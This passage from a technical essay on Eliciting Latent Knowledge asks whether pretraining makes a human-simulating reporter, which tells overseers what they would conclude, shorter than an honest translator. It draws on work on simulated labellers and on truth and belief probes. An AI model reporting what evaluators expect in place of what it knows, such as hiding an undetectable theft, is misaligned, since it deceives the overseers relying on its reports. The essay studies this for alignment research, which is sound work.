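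Christiano attributed the imbalance to redundancy. The world model already contains people who use language correctly, so specifying the language again for the translator repeats that information. One of his proposals for removing the simulator's advantage was to make the intended policy's language rules help specify the people, so that the rules would partly offset the complexity they add. Another, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, was to give the model less information about people or about the training process.

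In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he then argued that copying a human could be simpler than honest translation even for an AI that had no other need to predict people. The ELK report took such an AI as its main case.

### Why ARC set reuse aside

In an appendix on weight sharing, Christiano and colleagues write that a real predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and that reusing that model seems "almost inevitable" if training adjusts the predictor and the reporter together. They confirm that Christiano had this example in mind in his earlier posts, but they set it aside for two reasons.

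One reason to work on independent simulation is that it may be harder to prevent than reuse of the predictor's human model. Even if a developer stopped the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still build its own human model, and with a complicated enough predictor this would still be simpler than translation. A method that prevented this too would have to rely on something other than simplicity. They expected reuse and independent simulation to behave similarly in most other respects, so such a method would probably handle both. Working on independent simulation would also keep researchers from relying on tricks that only block reuse.

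The other reason was that "the reporter models humans by itself" is a simpler counterexample and applies in any domain, including ones where the predictor does not need to model people. They called the decision a small step forward.

This makes sense when searching for a method that works in the worst case, but it doesn't show which reporter is simpler given an ordinary pretrained model. In the worked case above, a penalty on description length selects the translator if the simulator must supply its own human model, and selects the simulator if it can reuse one from the predictor. A developer who tested the penalty only on predictors that know nothing about people would conclude that it worked.

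The two kinds of simulation may also differ in other respects. Christiano and colleagues assumed, when they proposed a penalty on computation, that the simulator would have to do its inference from scratch. If the predictor has already computed what the evaluator will conclude, the simulator can look that up too. This reuse would remove the advantage that the penalty depends on.

### Do people inside the predictor help the translator?

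A predictor that contains a model of people might seem to help the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in connection with a proposal to measure the complexity of the predictor and reporter together. A dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones also contains information about the predictor, so a learner that already has the dictionary and knows how people think may need fewer additional bits to specify the predictor. The translator's parameters would then both translate and help specify the predictor, and the combined description might be shorter than that of the predictor plus a simulator.

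One counterexample is a predictor that represents an enormous number of atoms but might still have a short description, because it uses simple physical laws that apply everywhere. The translator could still need a long dictionary, and that dictionary could do very little to shorten a description that is already short.

But the laws of physics aren't enough to predict a room with people in it. The predictor also needs information about which initial arrangements of atoms are likely, and that includes all its information about human psychology. Its description must therefore be long, and the translator might shorten it.

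Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator would save as many bits as the translator. Both reporters fully specify how the human answers questions, so either can help describe the people in the predictor. Suppose the translator takes 5,000 bits, the simulator takes 2,000, and either would save 1,500 bits of the predictor's information about people. Their net lengths are then 3,500 and 500 bits, and the gap is still 3,000. The translator would have to make up that gap by saving bits in the rest of the predictor, which contains no people. If that part is a set of physical laws 1,000 bits long, the translator can't save enough there to close the gap.

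They expected other attempts to use weight sharing to favour the translator to end the same way, and described them as "treading water", though they say in a footnote that the question isn't completely settled. In another footnote, they point out that the predictor needn't store people in its starting conditions, since it could begin from something simpler and let people evolve. They would treat that as a separate problem about learning inside the predictor.

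Their argument also concerns one particular kind of saving, in which a reporter helps to describe the predictor. They assume that the simulator is shorter to begin with and that the two reporters describe people equally well. The argument doesn't rule out a predictor that uses human concepts to make its predictions, which would make the dictionary itself short.

### Both reporters have to write like a person

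The comparison so far has treated the whole human model as something only the simulator needs. But if the labels are sentences, an honest reporter also has to predict how the evaluator would phrase the truth. "No", "It's gone" and "The thief has it" could all be correct answers to a question about the diamond, but only one of them is the label.

Suppose there are 32 equally good ways to state each true answer, and the evaluator always uses the same one. A translator that knows the facts but not the evaluator's habits might give each wording a probability of 1/32. Its loss, measured in the usual way for language models as the negative logarithm of the label's probability, is then 5 bits per answer. A simulator that predicts the wording exactly has zero loss. The two reporters no longer have the same loss even though every label is true, and with enough training answers the total difference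 outweighs the added complexity of learning the evaluator's habits. The translator therefore needs a model of human wording too.

In the worked case, suppose 3 × 10⁸ of the human model's 10⁹ bits cover how people express themselves and the rest cover what they believe and how they reason. Without reuse, the translator then takes 5 × 10⁸ bits, which is about half the length of the simulator instead of a fifth. If the part covering expression took more than about 8 × 10⁸ bits, the simulator would be shorter even without reuse.

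When the weights supply the human model, neither reporter needs its own bits for the wording. Reuse saves the simulator a billion bits and the translator 300 million, so it shifts the comparison by 700 million in the simulator's favor. The translator is back to the 2 × 10⁸ bits of its dictionary, plus a little for connecting its conclusions to the wording, while the simulator needs 10⁶. Counting the wording for both reporters makes the effect of pretraining smaller, but the simulator still needs fewer bits here.

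How much this matters depends on the labels, since yes-or-no questions leave almost no wording to predict. Christiano also suggested reducing the problem by penalising an answer only when the evaluator is confident that it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. A true answer in unusual words would then receive no penalty. He thought this approach still had a lot of problems and wasn't sure they could be solved.

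### Running time in a network of fixed depth

Christiano and colleagues analysed running time for predictors that reason with Bayes nets. Most present language models are instead transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers and do about the same amount of work per token whether the question is easy or hard. If the model of people is already in the weights, using it adds no running time, because those layers run anyway.

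Timing the reporter, as in the ELK report's pseudocode, would then do little to help the developer distinguish a translator from a simulator. In a model with 80 layers, a fine-tuned translator and a fine-tuned simulator both run through 80 layers per token. The translator had an advantage in the Bayes-net case because it skipped the human inference, but here skipping it saves no time.

The order of the steps still matters, because the simulator can't start until the footage has been forecast. Suppose an 80-layer predictor represents the theft by layer 30 and the forecast footage by layer 50. If translation takes 10 layers, the translator has its answer at layer 40. If simulating a person's judgment of the footage takes 20, the simulator has its answer at layer 70. Both finish within the 80 layers, so the translator gains no advantage by finishing sooner.

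If the judgment takes 35 layers, the simulator would finish at layer 85, but the network has only 80. It would have to take shortcuts, and if these cause mistakes on the training questions, the translator gets a lower loss. Depth can therefore favour the translator, but only if the training questions are hard enough for the simulator to run out of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers largely avoids this limit, because every new token gets another pass through all the layers and can build on what the model has already written.

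With text, the simulator often doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the evidence. Suppose an evaluator reads a proof and judges whether it is correct. The proof is in the prompt, so it is available from the first layer. The model may be able to predict early that a typical reader will accept the proof because it is tidy and ends where it should, but finding a subtle error in the ninth step could take many more layers. The simulator has to wait only when the evaluator judges something the model has yet to produce, such as an hour of forecast footage or the output of a program that hasn't run.

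A developer could make time matter again by penalising the reporter for using late information. This penalty would usually favour the translator in the case of the SmartVault's footage, but it would favour the simulator in the case of the flawed proof.

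## Is a model of writers a model of the evaluator?

A human simulator gains most from reusing the pretrained model's account of people if that account already describes the evaluator. But pretraining teaches the model how documents continue. Its *writer model*, meaning whatever it has learned about how writers think and what they would say next, covers an enormous number of people writing for their own reasons. A human simulator instead has to predict what one labeller, following instructions, concludes from particular evidence.

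A simulator can turn a model of writers into a model of the evaluator in two ways. It can select the right kind of person by giving the model a suitable context, which takes only as many bits as a prompt. It can also learn something the weights lack, usually by training on the labeller's past answers. How much selection and learning it needs depends on whose judgement the labels record, how carefully that person works, what form the evidence takes and how much the person knows.

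### One labeller among many writers

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, describes a *base model*, which has gone through pretraining and nothing else, as a "mixture of voices". Let *c* be the text so far, *u* what comes next, and *z* everything about the author that affects it. Then

p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) p(*z* | *c*) d*z*.

The prediction is an average over the writers who might have produced *c*, weighted by their probability. The model simulates one person only if the context concentrates p(*z* | *c*) on that person. Kang did this with backstories, first-person life stories that base models wrote in reply to open requests such as "Tell me about yourself". With a backstory in the context, base models matched the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than with earlier ways of assigning a persona.

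A wider test of how well models reproduce populations comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries and had 45 models predict what share of a group chose each option. Their score compares the model's prediction Q with the human shares P and with U, which gives every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

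The total variation distance (TVD) is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In practice, the benchmark averages the denominator over each dataset. If 70% of people choose one of four options and the rest split evenly among the other three, a model that gives the popular option 43% and divides the remainder evenly scores 40.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. Letting it reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.46. The best base model scored 15.90, and ten models scored below zero, which is worse than giving every option an equal share. Scores rose with model size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so current models may well do better.

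Predictions were worse when they were requested for a narrower group. On questions that Hu and colleagues picked because groups answer them differently, specifying people's gender lowered the score by an average of 1.24 points, and specifying how religious they were lowered it by 9.91. Group membership also leaves out much of what distinguishes one annotator from another. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how labels vary with the text and the annotator, suggests that for certain items individual differences may matter more than annotators' recorded characteristics.

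Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried to imitate individual labellers. In one of their datasets, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. Two small language models then predicted what a particular labeller would say about new pairs of sentences.

| What the model had to go on | Qwen3-4B, labels matched | Llama-3.2-3B, labels matched |
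|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary ID for the labeller | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| A written profile of the labeller's habits | 49.2% | 33.8% |
| 50 of the labeller's past answers | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| The profile and the 50 answers | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the labeller's past answers | 63.8% | 51.2% |

The profile alone added about two percentage points. Fine-tuning a separate set of extra weights for each labeller added 17 to 20 points. When the labellers shared one set of extra weights and were identified only by ID, the model distinguished them much less well. Selection therefore wasn't enough at this size. In models with 70 and 235 billion parameters, prompting closed more of the gap, especially in predicting the labels, but it didn't consistently improve how well the models imitated each labeller's way of explaining them.

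Even so, this kind of learning needn't add many bits. A program that can read the pretrained weights could store the labeller's past answers, rerun the fine-tuning and use the result. If there are *n* examples, each takes *b* bits to store, and the training code takes *k* bits, then

K(H | *M*) ≤ *nb* + *k*

for a simulator as accurate as the fine-tuned model. Suppose there are 300 examples of 100 tokens each, at 15.6 bits per token. They take 468,000 bits, which is less than half of the million that the earlier worked case allowed for connecting the human model to the evaluator, the evidence and the answer. The bound says nothing about the labels that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong.

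Those labellers also disagreed a lot. Each pair scored between 0.31 and 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The SmartVault's training set, by contrast, contains only questions that people can answer confidently. If any attentive adult would give the same label, the simulator needs little information about the particular person it is simulating.

### Writing and labelling

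Few people who write online are applying a labelling guide, but some text comes from careful judges, such as examiners and scientific reviewers. Instructions in the context make such authors more probable. Some evidence suggests that models can predict formal labelling fairly well. In SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.0 at predicting people's safety ratings of AI conversations and 45.8 at predicting their labels for how two sentences relate, but −19.2 at predicting their ratings of jokes.

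*Instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning that makes a base model follow requests, can improve or worsen the fit. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (answers spread evenly over the options). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people were nearly unanimous. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (*r* = −0.942), and at around 0.8 tuning began to lower the score.

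They attribute this to the two training objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people say, while the later training rewards it for settling on one good answer. In their statistical breakdown, tuning adds 6.46 points, probably because the model follows instructions better, and the narrower range of answers subtracts 1.74.

However, the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Kang found that base models were better than tuned ones at predicting what people say next in a conversation, and he blames much of the reported failure of simulation on asking an assistant to play a role. The two findings are compatible if tuning improves predictions where people agree and worsens them where people vary.

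ELK's training labels come from the end of the scale where people agree, so tuned models should fit them well. A good fit there is weak evidence of simulation, because when nearly everyone gives the correct answer, a model that just answers the question also matches most people's answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that as language models become harder to understand, it would be less and less clear whether a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

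Simulated graders tend to be too lenient when the task is grading work rather than answering survey questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative, and their ratings were uniformly more positive than those of real people, who made finer distinctions across eight aspects of quality. A few extra bits that lower every rating by the same amount could correct constant leniency, but they would not restore the missing distinctions.

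Other errors vary with the task. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that on tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, the agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where agents succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real people. These numbers concern how users behave during a task, not how they grade it. If graders' errors vary in the same way, the simulator will need examples of real grading to learn from.

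*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. As a first attempt at a remedy, it combined pairs of simulators that reproduce different parts of human behaviour.

### Footage and activations

If the predictor is a language model and the evaluator reads the same text, the writer model can use the evidence as it is. The SmartVault's evaluator watches footage, however, and the predicted footage may exist only as activations inside the predictor. The simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe has to translate the footage and the action sequence into the human's own variables. A text prompt can't do this, because the writer model needs some representation of what a person would see.

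Suppose the predictor and the writer model both represent their inputs as vectors of 4,096 numbers. A full linear map from one to the other has about 16.8 million entries, which take 134 million bits at 8 bits each. A map that uses only 16 directions needs 131,072 numbers, or about a million bits. Either map is far longer than a prompt, and the reporter has to learn it from examples.

Training on captioned video could supply most of this connection in advance, because a caption records what somebody wrote after seeing the footage, which is close to the information the simulator needs. A predictor trained only on camera footage would lack this connection. The direct translator also has to map the predictor's activations to words, so a missing connection makes both reporters harder to learn.

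### Knowing less than the model

A simulated evaluator shouldn't use knowledge that the real one lacks. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found an early sign that this is difficult. They had language models complete the records of well-known experiments, using names such as "Ms. Olson" for different participants. The larger models reproduced the main findings on whether people accept unfair offers of money, which sentences they misread as ungrammatical, and how far they obey orders to give electric shocks.

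In the fourth experiment, simulated participants estimated obscure quantities. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful, because earlier GPT models didn't seem to have it.

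Much newer models still have the problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 to questions about short texts. The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right. Six language models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be correct, got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable, was the worst match for the children. Random guessing got 37.8% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the children's than any model's was.

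Of the two models asked to simulate a weaker pupil, one largely ignored the instruction and the other still fell short. Flipping correct answers at random brought the average score down to the right level, but the flips carried no information about which questions children find hard.

Limiting what the model could read worked better. Balog and Bakken had each model pick at most four facts from a text, then removed the text and asked the questions. The gap in average score fell from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, so the improvement came mainly from the model having less information. This procedure takes few bits to describe, since it consists of two short prompts and a deletion.

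It didn't make the models err on the same questions as the pupils, though. The correlation between how hard each question was for the models and for the pupils was only 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.895 between two separate groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both guessers and pupils. When the models instead saw the question before picking out two facts, the correlation was higher, at best 0.455, but their average scores were still much too high. Reproducing a particular population's mistakes seems to need more than a simple restriction.

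Other work suggests the same. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it "competence leakage" when a simulated learner uses knowledge outside its assigned profile. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), simulated novices reasoned more coherently than real ones, and prompts with more context made the problem worse. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, doubt that a smaller model would solve it, because models' limitations differ from people's.

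Truthfulness training doesn't seem to fully explain why models struggle to "unknow" things. Base models struggle with this too, and though they make many typical human errors, they usually make them less often than people do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports these findings and proposes adding a second model that estimates how likely the simulated person is to know a fact, and lets an answer through with that probability.

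If an ELK reporter simulates an evaluator who knows more than the real one, the extra knowledge matters only where the real evaluator gets something wrong. On the SmartVault's easy training cases, the real evaluator is right, so the simulated one is too, and the loss is the same. Training on those cases therefore doesn't force the simulator to reproduce the gaps in the evaluator's knowledge.

In the undetectable theft, the evaluator can recognise a theft but errs because the evidence is missing. A simulator can make the same error by reading only the footage and the actions, without copying any weakness in the evaluator's reasoning. In the pupils' test, taking information away from the models changed their scores far more reliably than telling them to be less able, which suggests that missing information is easier to simulate than limited ability. With a flawed proof, the evaluator has all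 the evidence and still misses the error. To predict that mistake, the simulator has to know which errors this evaluator overlooks, and the measurements suggest that it would have to learn much of this from the evaluator's own labels.

### Evaluators who left no text behind

A developer could also try to make the evaluator harder to simulate, for instance by having the vault's operator provide the labels, as in the round of ARC's game described earlier. Those labels depend on a plan that only the operator knew. Books and security reports contain many accounts by people who planned break-ins, but no corpus pairs this operator's plan with this footage.

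Evaluators with AI assistants are even less like anything in a corpus. Christiano and colleagues imagine assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that the evaluator learns concepts nobody had when the training text was written. Proposals for training such assistants generally involve dividing a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. The ELK report assumes, for the sake of argument, that this training works and that the assistants describe their findings honestly.

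In both cases the breaker can instead propose the thorough simulator, which makes the best inferences it can within human concepts and doesn't need to imitate a real person. With operator labels, this simulator gets a training case wrong only if the predictor has failed to detect the tampering, and then the direct translator gets it wrong too.

With AI assistants, the simulator bases its answers on the best human-understandable picture of the world that the assistants could produce with the available compute. Compute is limited because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more of it than training the predictor alone. They see no reason why explaining something should take as little compute as learning to predict it. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to also explain why a protein folds as it does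 might take far more compute. The predictor could then have learned things that the assistants had no time to work out, and the simulator would not report a theft that relied on one of them.

Labels from the operator mostly increase the computation the simulator needs. Checking a hundred possible weaknesses in the camera software takes longer than thinking of three, but the instruction "check every weakness you can think of" is short. It may even be shorter than a description of one hurried viewer, because language models readily answer as experts. The simulator no longer has to reproduce that viewer's blind spots, and the human concepts it reasons with may already be in the pretrained weights.

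AI assistants can also lengthen the description. If they teach the evaluator ten million bits of new physics that nobody had written down, the pretrained model of writers won't contain it. The simulator can store the physics itself. If the predictor has learned the same physics, the simulator could look it up there instead, but it would need a translation for that part of the predictor's knowledge. Better evaluators could therefore require the simulator to have a longer description or to do some of the translator's work.

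Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the evaluator the best possible model of the world. *Imitative generalization*, a speculative proposal, searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict most accurately. An evaluator who adopted the resulting picture could label cases that a simulator limited to what assisted science had found would get wrong. But the most accurate picture might not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber, in which case the evaluator could use it to label only the footage.

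## Does pretraining on human text make direct translation cheap too?

Most human text is about things other than the writer's mind, such as where a train stopped or which window a burglar broke. To predict such text well, a model has to keep track of the things it describes, in a form it can easily turn into the words people use for them. Pretraining could therefore shorten the direct translator as well as the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in a person's model of the world to be some function of the predictor's variables. If the predictor learned from text, that function might be little more than copying, in which case most of the mapping the translator needs would already be in the weights.

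Burns and colleagues argue that common training objectives can lead models to represent truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. One reason is that representing the truth can save space. Suppose a model learns from ten witnesses' accounts of a theft. It could store each account separately, or store one account plus a note of what each witness missed. If the witnesses mostly agree, the second way takes less space, and the model ends up representing the theft itself. But where nearly all writers repeat the same mistake, the account that best predicts their writing contains the mistake.

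In the earlier worked example, the translator took 200 million bits and had to shrink by more than 99.5% to become shorter than a simulator that reuses the model of people. But experiments with real models suggest that the translator may need far fewer than 200 million bits for some questions.

### What a working probe shows about cost

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at every layer. If the list *x* has 4,096 entries, a linear probe consists of 4,096 weights *w* and one offset *b*. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

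p = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and save the activations from one layer. They then adjust *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each new statement's activations lie along it.

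A probe this simple can do almost no reasoning. If it classifies new statements correctly, the model must already have computed something close to the answer and stored it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Success with a large neural network as the probe would be weaker evidence, since that network might compute the answer itself.

A successful probe also puts an upper bound on the translator's conditional description length. At 8 bits per number, the 4,097 numbers take 32,776 bits, and specifying one of 32 layers takes another 5. A translator as accurate as the probe therefore needs at most

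K(D | *M*) ≤ 32,781 + *c*

bits, where *c* covers the short program that applies the probe. One set of weights can serve for many questions because each statement passes through the model first. The model has learned from text what "diamond" and "pedestal" mean, so the probe doesn't need a dictionary entry for either.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe for what somebody believes. It has just as many weights, so if it works, it puts the same upper bound on the number of bits a simulator needs. A simulator and a direct translator could still need different numbers of bits, since these are only upper bounds. Probes can show how accurately each kind of answer can be read with this many bits, how much of the network it can be read from, and whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another.

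### Probes for truth

Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needs no labels, because people may not know the right ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". It subtracts each group's average activations to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two statements, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

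[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is near zero, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one option, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends largely on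 UnifiedQA.

Probes trained on labelled data have since done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to predict, with 94% accuracy, whether unambiguous statements were true.

High accuracy on one kind of statement doesn't guarantee that a probe detects truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they rated true negated statements false and false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe that gives a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" may only be detecting that Paris and France are associated.

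Researchers disagree about how widely a single truth direction applies. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks and that the directions for different tasks are at right angles to each other. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering, though only capable models seemed to have a consistent truth direction. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), both findings can be correct, because models have some directions that cover many domains and others that cover only a few.

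This disagreement has a limited effect on the translator's length. If thirty domains each needed their own probe, the probes would take about a million bits in total, which equals the simulator's length in the worked case and is only 0.5% of the original dictionary's. The harder problem would be supplying correct labels in every domain.

### A probe that finds Alice's opinion

CCS assumes that few features of a model's activations, apart from truth, are consistent in the way its formula requires. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 or 0 for each question *q*, according to any rule, and let the probe give p⁺ = *h*(*q*) and p⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*). Both terms of the formula are then zero. The rule could be whether the answer is "Yes", whether Alice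 thinks it is, or whether the question ends in a particular word.

They then tested which property CCS and similar methods find in practice. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes were no better than chance at distinguishing favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many had learned to detect the added word instead. Another prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her verdict on each review before asking for the model's own. The researchers chose her verdicts at random, and the probes predicted those verdicts instead of the tone of the review.

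A subtler prompt described only Alice's habits. She identified the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company. She disliked capitalism, so she always gave the wrong answer for those texts. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other label-free methods mostly still predicted the correct topic.

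Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not track Alice's opinion itself. In the film-review experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's verdict and the model's answer use the same word, "positive" or "negative".

Probes trained on correct labels still recovered the truth well throughout these experiments, because Alice's answers differed from those labels often enough to distinguish the two. ELK's training cases can't distinguish the evaluator's conclusion from the truth, because the two never differ there.

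Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help predict internet text. Selecting one of a thousand candidates would add only about 10 bits to the translator's description, but it is difficult to know which one to select. Pretraining can therefore make the translator's description very short without making the translator easier to distinguish from a simulator.

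### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues came closer to the ELK setup in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When he judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks only for words such as "not".

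The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the person in the prompt would say" fit the labels equally well, so a probe could learn either one. Similarly, the translator and the simulator fit the reporter's training data equally well.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on Alice's correct labels, and the floor was 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's labels. A probe recovers

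(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

of the gap between them.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap when its probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. It recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, when the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes had mostly learned the correct answer, even though the model was giving Bob's. The share recovered was also higher when the original model was more capable.

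Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This would make sense if the model works out the correct answer before converting it to Bob's. A reporter that reads the middle layers could then be a translator, while a reporter with the same number of weights that reads the last layers could be a simulator of Bob.

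Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which they count as further evidence that the model represents knowledge independently of context. The result may also mean that something close to Bob's answer remains readable while the model answers as Alice.

Bob isn't much like a human evaluator, though. The researchers added him by fine-tuning models that had already learned arithmetic and grammar from text, and few writers make his addition error. A real evaluator may make mistakes that are common in writing. A pretrained model could represent such mistakes as widely as it represents facts, so a probe that finds the truth instead of Bob's answer might still find a typical reader's opinion when the evaluator is human.

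### Truth and belief in the same network

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) compared how well probes could read facts and beliefs from the same network. In one of the stories used, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A claim follows each version, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the claim was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Each probe took its input from one of Mistral-7B's *attention heads*, which are components that move information between positions in the text.

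Many heads outside the first few layers accurately indicated whether the claim was true. For Noor's belief, most heads did no better than chance, but one group in the middle layers was over 80% accurate. The truth was therefore available in much more of the network than Noor's belief was.

The model's own answers had a similar bias. On a benchmark of such stories, it identified the character's belief 95% of the time when the character had seen the change, but only 33% of the time when the character hadn't. The researchers then used their probes to find a direction for false claims that the character believes. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the 33% to 66%, so the directions the probes found could affect the model's answers.

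Larger models seem to represent characters' beliefs better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that belief probes improve with model size and fine-tuning. The 2025 survey adds that even Pythia-70m, a small model, can accurately represent what an all-knowing observer would believe. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could read a character's belief from many attention heads in multimodal models. If the translator has an advantage because truth is easier to find, that advantage may therefore shrink as models improve.

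In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model reports a character's belief or the reality. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". The researchers copied small parts of the activations from one prompt to another and checked which parts changed the answer.

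One part, which the researchers call the value slot, holds the colour. It works in nearly the same way for belief and reality. When they found the slot using one kind of question, it had on average 87% to 95% as much control over answers to the other kind, depending on the model.

A second part, the router, is at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. Belief and reality have separate routers. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%.

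These results don't make either reporter clearly shorter. An eight-dimensional part of a 4,096-number activation takes about 262,000 bits to specify, whether it selects belief or reality. In a prompt, "Anna thinks" and "In fact" differ by only a few tokens. The plain prompt "The cup is" produced the real colour 75% to 100% of the time, so the translator may be a few bits shorter.

In some of the texts, the model had to infer a character's belief from what she had seen, which is a small version of what the human simulator does. When the researchers changed which event the character saw, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. The model stored the inferred colour in the same slot as a stated one. Models with 3 billion parameters did this unreliably, but those with 7 billion did it well.

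However, Steele and colleagues' texts state the real colour, so the model only has to find the right clause. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) instead uses facts that models learn in pretraining. It compares false statements that a historical figure would have believed, such as that light waves travel through the "luminiferous aether", with false statements on similar topics that the same person would have rejected.

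A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of statement with 95.2% accuracy. Truth probes had about 96% accuracy, but on a separate set of statements, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable. The direction for what the person would believe was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

The two also stayed mostly separate when the model played the historical figure. With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the right person every time. Fine-tuning it on in-character answers raised the truth score of that person's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

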